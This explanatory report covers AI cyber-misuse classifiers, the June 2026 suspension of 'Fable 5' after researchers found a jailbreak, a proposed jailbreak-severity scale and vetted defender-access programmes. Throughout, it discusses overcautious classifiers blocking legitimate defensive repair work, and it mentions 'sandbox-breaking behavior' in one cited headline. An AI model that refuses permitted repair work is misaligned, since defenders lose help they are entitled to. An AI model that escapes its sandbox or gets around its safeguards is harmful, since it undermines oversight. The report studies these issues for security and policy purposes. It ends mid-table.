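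*High-risk dual use* covers dangerous work that security professionals do every day, including exploit development and penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who does it and who authorised it. Anthropic planned to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

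*Low-risk dual use* covers work that leans towards defence, such as scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other models or tools could already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.

*Benign use* includes secure coding, debugging, installing patches and fixing flaws that are simple or already identified. The classifiers are not supposed to block any of this.

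The table places five common requests in this scheme and shows what changed when Opus 5 came out later in July.

| Request | Category | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known flaw | Benign | Allowed, with mistaken blocks | Allowed, with fewer mistaken blocks |
| Find flaws in source code | Low-risk if other available tools could find them, otherwise high-risk | Partly blocked | Allowed |
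| Find flaws in a compiled program | Not listed separately | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write a proof of concept | Not listed | Unclear | Unclear |
| Write an exploit | High-risk | Blocked | Blocked |

The benign category covers flaws that someone has already identified. But people often ask an assistant to repair code without knowing what is wrong with it, so the assistant first has to find the flaw. Under Fable 5's original rules, the same request could count as benign, low-risk or high-risk depending on how well hidden the flaw turned out to be.

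The lack of an entry for proofs of concept is a more serious gap, because a good repair usually needs a proof of concept. The Opus 5 system card describes exemptions for verified users doing "vulnerability research and verification", which suggests that the classifiers may block an ordinary user who tries to confirm a flaw by triggering it. But a developer who asks for a fix and a test to go with it is doing secure coding, and the test may be a proof of concept. The classifiers probably allow code that triggers a flaw when it comes with a repair, and are more likely to block it when it is requested by itself. Anthropic could clarify this by adding one line to its list.

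### The reason for blocking exploits but not repair

Anthropic acknowledges in its July post that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch, and gives this as its reason for blocking automatic exploit generation. Knowledge of flaws will spread anyway, so Anthropic tries to withhold help with turning that knowledge into an attack.

The post argues that finding flaws is justified because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. It calls this the security community's long-held view and cites the US government's support for disclosing flaws responsibly.

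The experiments with patches support this line for browsers and operating systems. Even weak models could use a patch to locate a flaw, so attackers refused that help by one model could easily get it from another. Far fewer models could finish an exploit, so blocking exploit writing on the best models denies attackers help they can't easily get elsewhere, at least until other models catch up.

Separating attacks from repairs is of little use when the vulnerability is a missing permission check. Testing the repair takes the same steps as the attack, so a classifier can't block the attack and still allow the test.

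Fable 5's rule on finding flaws was also difficult to apply. Anthropic wanted to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not find. But nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it, and the threshold changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. A classifier would have to estimate the difficulty during the search.

### Source code and compiled programs

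Anthropic adopted a simpler test for Opus 5. Anyone may use the model to search source code for flaws, but the classifiers still block searches of compiled programs. The company wanted its coding customers to write safer software, but it gave up a good deal of control because Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

The form of the code is a rough guide to who is asking. A company that writes a program has its source code, while an outsider who wants to attack a closed-source program usually has only the compiled files. This works fairly well for Windows, where Xiao and colleagues' models had to work from compiled files.

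Screening requests by whether the user can supply the source code works badly for open-source software, because anyone can get the code. An attacker studying Firefox, Linux or WordPress can make the same request as a maintainer and supply the same files. For these programs, the main obstacle left for an attacker is the assistant's block on writing exploits.

The rule also hinders some defenders. A hospital may want to examine a device before buying it, and a company may depend on a program whose maker has gone out of business. Neither has the source code. Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, but blocks these searches because attackers make them more often.

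To check whether the new rule worked as intended, Anthropic sampled traffic that its probes had flagged as flaw finding and had a language model sort it by type. Opus 5 blocked far fewer searches for flaws in source code than Fable 5 did, and only slightly fewer searches for flaws in compiled programs. The two models' classifiers caught nearly the same share of a separate set of harmful examples.

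### The safety margin

Every classifier misses some hostile requests and blocks some honest ones. Making it stricter reduces the misses but blocks more honest requests. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers strict enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the *safety margin*.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but considered that acceptable because it allowed the model's other abilities to be made widely available. The margin also gives some protection when the screening fails. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier probably gets help only with harmless requests, and still has to get past the rest of the screening to obtain an exploit.

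When hostile requests are rare, most of the people blocked by even an accurate classifier can be honest. Suppose that 1,000 of every 1,000,000 requests are hostile, and that the classifier blocks 99% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the others. It would then block 990 hostile requests and 19,980 honest ones.

| Illustration (invented numbers) | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
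| Hostile | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,970 | 979,030 |

Honest users account for 19,980 of the 20,970 blocks, or about 95%, even though the classifier stopped nearly all the hostile requests and blocked only 2% of the honest ones. Honest requests are so numerous that 2% of them far outnumber all the hostile ones.

The result depends heavily on how rare hostile requests are. If one request in 100 were hostile instead of one in 1,000, two-thirds of the blocked requests would come from honest users.

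A wider margin would catch more hostile requests but also block more honest ones. With the same numbers, suppose Anthropic could catch nine of the ten hostile requests that got through, but only by flagging 4% of honest requests instead of 2%. It would block another 19,980 honest requests, or 2,220 for each extra hostile one. That might be justified if a hostile request would have produced a working browser exploit and the honest users only had to accept an answer from Opus 4.8, but not if the hostile request was for something any search engine could supply.

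### From Opus 5 to Fable 5.2

Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic expected the model's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Part of the reduction comes from the new rule, which no longer blocks searches of source code, and part comes from fewer mistakes on work the rules already allowed. Anthropic did not say how much each contributed, so readers can't tell from the figure how much more accurate the classifiers had become.

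The main rules have changed little since then, although Anthropic has adjusted the safety margin several times.

| Model | Rules | Safety margin and blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (July) | Opens source-code flaw finding to everyone | About 85% fewer interventions than Fable 5 expected |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Opens source-code flaw finding to everyone, otherwise as Fable 5 | Wider margin because the model is more capable; fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 at launch, but likelier to trigger than Opus 5's safeguards |
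| Opus 5.5 (September) | Same as Opus 5 | Temporarily wider margin |
| Fable 5.2 (November) | Still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The details for Fable 5.1 come from the Anthropic system card that also contains the model's exploit scores. The November figure comes from *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) and reflects early testing in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

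A classifier may block fewer requests because it has become better at telling hostile requests from honest ones, or because its makers have narrowed the safety margin. The first change means it wrongly blocks fewer honest requests and misses fewer hostile ones, while the second lets more hostile requests through. Anthropic's statement about robustness implies that most of the reduction came from a better classifier, but the number of blocks alone can't confirm this.

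In the illustration above, a 60% cut would lower the share of honest requests wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.8%. The classifier would then block 7,992 honest requests and 990 hostile ones, so honest users would still account for 89% of the blocks.

Smaller models have similar limits. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* (Constantin, 2026) describes Sonnet 5.5 as the first Sonnet model with cyber safeguards. But an older Anthropic help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, shows that earlier Sonnet models already had some. The change in September was probably to the stricter kind of safeguard.

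Anthropic's descriptions of its own rules do not always agree. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the generally available models "block most cyber work". That sounds much stricter than the July categories, which class repair and everyday defence as benign. The two are compatible only if "cyber work" means the specialised work of security professionals, excluding ordinary secure programming.

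Anthropic's statements on malware analysis are harder to reconcile. The July post's list of benign uses includes taking malware apart to see how it works. An October help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and suggests that professionals apply for an exemption. Either Anthropic changed its policy or its classifiers could not apply the original one reliably.

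According to the same page, all users may look for flaws in their own source code. In the version that replaced it, Anthropic lists only reviewing code, patching known issues and sorting security alerts as work that needs no verification. Reviewing code can include looking for flaws, so the rule may be the same, but a developer could reasonably wonder whether it had changed.

### Other developers

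OpenAI has also combined automated screening with restricted access. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model since superseded, it withheld full access from outside software and reserved sensitive uses for vetted programmes, according to AllMind AI. Anthropic's arrangement is broadly similar, but the similarity doesn't show whether OpenAI's current models treat a proof of concept as part of a fix or as the beginning of an attack, and such exact boundaries matter most for repair. The four categories are Anthropic's own, so developers can't assume that assistants from OpenAI or Google separate requests in the same way.

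### The same request from owner and attacker

A maintainer might paste the message program into a coding assistant and ask what is wrong with it before repairing it, and an attacker might ask the same question before breaking in. The code and the correct answer are the same in both cases. A maintainer can add that they own the program, but an attacker can make the same claim.

Whether a request falls in Anthropic's high-risk category depends on who is doing the work and what permission they have, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the text. It can only estimate how often people who send such a request mean harm and how much harm the answer could do. Developers therefore offer exemptions to users whose identity they have checked.

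Several harmless answers can also add up to something dangerous. The maintainer of the message program might ask why it crashes, then request a fix and a test that fails on the old version. Each request is an ordinary part of repair, but together the answers cover the first three stages of an attack.

The classifier can still block the work of gaining control through a flaw in a browser's memory. But for a missing permission check, it would have to block one of the ordinary requests, and none is an obvious one to block.

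Anthropic partly addresses this problem with classifiers that assess conversations as well as single messages, and whose training emphasises long tasks. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, which can reveal a purpose that was unclear from any single exchange. But classifiers that assess the whole conversation may flag a later question because of an innocent earlier one. Monitoring can lead Anthropic to close an account, but only after the user has received the answers.

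### How well the screening stops clear abuse

The published tests mostly use plainly malicious requests. SC Media reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task when testers didn't try to bypass them.

For Opus 5, Anthropic also hired outside testers to attempt a set of assigned tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated system from the security company Gray Swan made 150 attempts at each task without success. Anthropic's own test tasks include ransomware, data theft and exploiting known flaws in widely used software, so they cover part of the n-day problem.

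These results are good evidence that casual misuse of Opus 5 is difficult. They are weaker evidence about determined attackers, who may have more time than the testers did. The tests also show little about the middle of the scale, where people disagree about what the classifier should block. Testers can easily score whether it blocks ransomware, because everyone agrees that it should. To score how it handles proofs of concept, they would first have to decide which ones it should allow.

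### What the screening costs defenders

Complaints began before Opus 5. In early April 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code had started blocking exploit development and vulnerability analysis that had worked a few days earlier. One user, Tim Becker, got the same error in each of several exploit-development sessions he tried to resume. Later that month, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, the first model on which it tested its new safeguards before a wider release of models like Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*.

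Some of these blocks were deliberate, because Anthropic's rules restrict exploit development. The complaints about vulnerability analysis are more relevant to repair. They show that some defenders were blocked from work they considered legitimate, but they don't show how many.

Anthropic initially reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions led to a fallback. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that this average means little to people whose work tends to trigger the classifier. It adds that developers had reported false alarms on standard questions about server software and system configuration, though nobody had counted them. The 5% figure also predates the June withdrawal, and Anthropic says the classifier it added afterwards flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

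A low rate per session implies an even lower rate per request. If a session contained 20 requests and mistakes occurred at random, a 5% chance of at least one fallback would correspond to about 0.26% per request, far below the 2% in the illustration. Still, if one request in 1,000 were hostile and the classifier caught 99% of them, honest users would account for nearly three-quarters of the blocks.

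To measure the effect on defenders more directly for Opus 5, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, and Anthropic expects the experience to be similar to that of earlier Opus models.

The comparison between the two models is probably sound, since it used the same sample for both, but it may understate how much the safeguards hinder defensive work. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already had safeguards, and users who had run into them may have stopped asking for certain kinds of help or moved to another company's model, so the sample would not include the requests they no longer made. A language model also classified which requests were defensive, so any bias it shares with the classifiers would hide some of their mistakes.

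Blocks may also have lowered Fable 5's score in Endor Labs' repair test. Running the same repairs with the safeguards on and off would separate the model's mistakes from the classifier's. It would also show how many flaws stay unrepaired, which is more useful to defenders than a count of blocks.

Anthropic has responded to the complaints by saying that it is still reducing false alarms and that defenders can apply for exemptions. However, it warns approved users that the classifiers may still block work their exemption allows. Large customers can also scan their code with Mythos 5.2 through a separate product, Claude Security, without joining the exemption programme. Because the product controls what the model does, Anthropic doesn't have to infer the user's intentions from each request.

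## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for every user on 12 June. The US government had imposed export controls after learning that the model's safeguards had let through some work on vulnerable code. Anthropic and many security experts replied that the work was ordinary repair.

### From release to return

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 as soon as it came out. Its researchers found that the model would repair code it had refused to review for security, and that the model's output led to scripts for testing the repairs.

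Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, described how this finding reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including Anthropic's competitors' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

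On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards that only trusted partners could use. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

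The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### Two accounts of Amazon's report

Amazon's report still does not appear to be public, so outsiders depend on accounts from those who have read it, including Anthropic and Katie Moussouris. Moussouris's company, Luta Security, helps organisations handle reports of flaws. Anthropic had asked for her opinion, and in mid-June she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. She and Anthropic both concluded that the results were not dangerous, but their accounts differ.

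Anthropic accepts that the researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, but calls it borderline. In its view, the jailbreak gave access only to probably harmless work inside the safety margin. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris denies that there was any bypass. She argues that the model did defensive work in response to defensive requests, and that removing this behaviour would make it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

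Anthropic and Moussouris also describe the output differently. Anthropic writes that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris writes of scripts for testing patches, which took several manual steps to produce. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she also said that such scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code". Both may be describing the same thing, since a good test of a repair triggers the flaw. But Anthropic's description is more worrying if the code did more than that, and only the report could show whether it did.

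Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws as minor and already known. Moussouris says that the researchers had also planted new ones. A model may remember a known flaw from its training data, but it has to find a newly planted one itself, so Fable 5 showed slightly more skill if her account is right.

Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with weaker models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the one demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had got no further than crashes on ExploitBench. The demonstration is therefore poor evidence of an exceptional ability to attack.

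Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat it without the report. The flaws in the report were easy enough for weaker models to find, so the comparison can't show how Fable 5 would have handled harder ones once it was past the same safeguard, a question that mattered to the government. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, but a test on easy flaws was unlikely to expose one.

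### Why the government acted

The formal reason Lutnick gave in the letter was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He again referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

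This fear explains why partners lost access to Mythos 5, which the jailbreak alone does not. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and was protected instead by restricting access to chosen partners. A worry about who those partners were would be a reason to end their access, whereas a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was not.

Officials already had such a worry before Amazon's call. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of Mythos users, and that officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been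 jailbroken* (2026) cites a report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials didn't raise this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Amazon's finding may therefore have set off a decision that some officials already wanted.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, publicly defended the order. He said the jailbreak removed the barrier between a consumer product and the hacking abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted the government to regulate as a cyberweapon. He argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon had to be considered serious. He also said that the government asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after Amodei refused.

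The argument is a good one if the jailbreak really gave access to those abilities, which is what Anthropic and Moussouris deny.

Other officials complained mainly about Anthropic's conduct. One spoke of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Several sources said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of a 2 June executive order, which sets up a voluntary system for showing new models to officials before release. Another official told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

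Sources close to Anthropic dispute most of this. They say the first call contained no details, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release. If officials gave no details, Anthropic could not have repaired the safeguard in 90 minutes. It could still have switched Fable 5 off for a weekend while it found out more, and officials seem to have resented that it didn't.

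In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, so the two statements don't contradict each other, but they don't show what evidence the government had on 12 June.

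### The case for caution

The order is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to what Amazon found. Officials knew that a safeguard had let something through within days of the launch, and that the model behind it was exceptionally good at attacks. Nobody in the government could be sure by Friday evening that the gap was as narrow as Anthropic said. Users can recover from a few weeks without a new model, but nobody can take back a working browser exploit once a criminal has it.

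A government also can't simply accept the developer's word, because the developer earns money while the model stays online. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was almost certainly right this time, but warned that one day a company will probably say everything is fine and be very wrong. *The Once and Future Fable #3* calls the affair "about as stupid as it could have been", yet argues that the White House needs the power to have such a model taken offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency.

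In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was fair, transparent and written into law. According to The Decoder, Amodei warned in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death" if it gave access to dangerous scientific knowledge.

The precautionary argument supports a short pause much better than an 18-day one. Officials needed to know whether other models could do the same work and whether the jailbreak also gave access to anything harder. Skilled testers could probably have answered the first question within a few days and made a good start on the second.

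The government also could not reasonably have waited for a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make one. Before the launch, the company and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a *universal* jailbreak, one that gives access to a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic expected somebody eventually would.

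### The security experts' objections

On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories on Monday, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and SC Media later counted over 100. The signatories argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability, and that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they also said Fable 5's safeguards had been a joke among security workers on launch day because they blocked so much basic defensive work.

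Moussouris acknowledged that most of the signatories had not seen the report they were judging. Their claim about other models is better supported for finding flaws than for exploiting them, since Mythos Preview had completed far more exploits than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. The letter therefore understated what attackers would have gained if Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely. But the signatories were right that nobody had publicly shown such a failure.

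An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Much of the dispute arose because the government and Anthropic judged the jailbreak by different standards. The government considered the capabilities of the model behind the safeguards, and by that standard any way around Fable 5's safeguards is alarming. Anthropic considered what the jailbreak had actually got the model to produce, which makes a jailbreak serious only if the output is dangerous.

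In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the worrying ability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested others against the same standard. They also asked about the order's legal basis. Export-control experts had told Reuters that people use AI models remotely and that the export regulations do not cover remote use. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI considered the order "on very shaky legal ground".

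Several critics of the process still wanted the government to have a role. Senator Mark Warner said that export restrictions on advanced models might sometimes be justified, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. In August a group of senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) that the government could not be passive about these abilities. They also criticised the secrecy of the June order.

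### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Moussouris had seen an export rule hinder defenders before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among the United States and dozens of other countries to coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology. In 2013 the members added "intrusion software", roughly meaning tools for breaking into computers. By her account, the wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws, responding to break-ins and coordinating defences. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the wording and won exemptions for defensive work.

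The comparison holds in an important respect. Someone who reports a flaw to a maintainer in another country may need to send a proof of concept that an attacker would also want. A rule based only on technical content will restrict the reporter as well as the attacker. The June order also restricted partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software.

However, the solution to the 2013 problem is hard to copy. Negotiators exempted work done for defence, and a regulator can enforce such an exemption by asking a company why it sent an exploit abroad and punishing it for lying. An AI company usually can't check a user's purpose in this way. The precedent is also a better argument for narrower controls than for none, because the negotiators kept the rule when they exempted defensive work.

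The two measures also differed in form. The Wassenaar wording was a general rule that anyone could read and criticise, but correcting it took years. Lutnick's letter named two models from one company and took effect at once. The government could withdraw it in 18 days, but other developers learned little from it about how to avoid a similar letter.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris also cites the 1990s US export rule that classed strong encryption as a munition. Because of it, browsers and web services used weak encryption that attackers could break. The example shows how long a badly designed export rule can do harm, but it is a weaker comparison because encryption mostly protects people, whereas a model like Mythos 5 can write exploits as well as patches.

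### A stricter classifier

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others.

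The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this when it announced the change, but did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defence. After the announcement, she replied that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. The extra false alarms support her claim that blocking the technique would hinder repair, though she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block it. Without a count of the false alarms, nobody outside the company can tell how much the classifier hinders repair.

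Willison (2026), a software developer, argued during the suspension that a coding model that avoids security flaws is failing at the main part of its job, because people use these models to fix bugs, and security flaws are the most important bugs to fix.

Anthropic later moved towards this view. It opened source-code searches to all users of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which allowed the kind of security review that Fable 5 had refused in June.

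The government kept some control as well. According to DW, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing them. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order, so they may feel some pressure to follow it.

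### Measuring a jailbreak by what it adds

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

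Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- **Capability gain**, or uplift: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

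Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and repeat.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component that many Java programs used, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. If a jailbreak produced the same finding today, it would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing new.

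If Anthropic's account of Amazon's report is correct, that jailbreak would also be CJS-0, since weaker models could produce everything it elicited. The scale therefore supports the position Anthropic took in the dispute, which is a reason for the partners to try it on jailbreaks of their own models before adopting it. This doesn't make the scale wrong, and measuring uplift is a sensible way to avoid recalling a model over something that any competitor's model will do.

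The weakest part of the draft is that assessors stop once they score the capability gain as zero. That score may only mean that the testers tried easy flaws. By stopping there, assessors miss the question about breadth, which could show whether the technique also works on harder flaws. They would need to try a jailbreak on difficult flaws before scoring it zero, as somebody should have done with Amazon's technique before either side declared it dangerous or harmless.

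Assessors may raise a score afterwards but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak depends on a fundamental ability of the model that the developer can't quickly block. Moussouris cited almost the same fact as her reason for leaving Fable 5 alone. The draft doesn't make clear whether assessors could raise a score of zero for this reason.

A jailbreak's score also depends on what other companies release. If each developer compares its model with competitors' models, every new model with weak safeguards lowers the scores of jailbreaks in all the others, even though the danger to users is no smaller.

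A published patch can have a similar effect. If it repairs a missing permission check, it already gives an attacker nearly everything needed to exploit the flaw. A jailbreak that helped with the attack would therefore score close to zero, even if thousands of unpatched servers were still vulnerable.

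## Access for verified defenders and the limit set by open-weight models

A classifier can't distinguish a maintainer from an attacker who sends the same request, but a company can ask for a passport, a business registration or evidence of past security work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run programmes that relax the rules for vetted customers. These programmes cover only models that stay under the company's control, whereas anyone can download the open-weight model GLM-5.3 without proving who they are.

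### Who gets in and what they may do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company began in April by giving Mythos Preview to invited launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

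In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top of the three tiers in its Cyber Verification Program. One tier, *Defense Access*, covers incident response, malware analysis and confirming reported flaws. Individuals can join, including volunteer maintainers and people who report flaws for rewards. They need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

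*Red Team Access* adds penetration testing and exploit development. It is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a catalogued flaw. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. *Specialized Access* covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight software, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic and the US government review its applicants together. Members of every tier must normally let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse.

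OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. *Daybreak Blue* relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. *Daybreak Red*, for approved organisations, adds models trained for security research. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. Shao reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) that only a small number of customers could use it at first. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval by September.

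OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models in different access tiers completed advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. Blue removes the outside screening, but the model still refuses most of these requests because of its training.

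Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns. A model that refuses nearly all openly offensive requests can still write exploits in a benchmark, so its refusal rate is a poor guide to what it can produce.

Flynn (2026) announced Google's equivalent, the Fairwind Program, in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. It had more than 650 partners at the time. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software get priority. Partners get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber inside CodeMender, a system that finds and verifies flaws, then writes and checks the fixes. They must restrict it to their internal security staff.

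| Tier | Who can apply | PoC to confirm a repair | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Probably, as part of "validation" | No |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Yes | Yes |
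| Google Fairwind | Governments and selected partners | CodeMender verifies flaws and fixes | Not specified |

The entry for Blue is unclear because OpenAI lists "patch validation" under Blue and "proof-of-concept exploit development" under Red. SiliconANGLE adds that Blue doesn't cover determining whether a newly discovered flaw is exploitable. A maintainer who wants a 24-character message to test a new length check probably needs Blue at most. Showing that the same message could give an attacker control would require Red.

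Individuals can't apply to either company for permission to write exploits. A volunteer who needs an exploit to convince colleagues that a flaw is serious has to work through an approved organisation, write one by hand or use another model.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

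Progress on open-source software is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last two rows are derived from the first two.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
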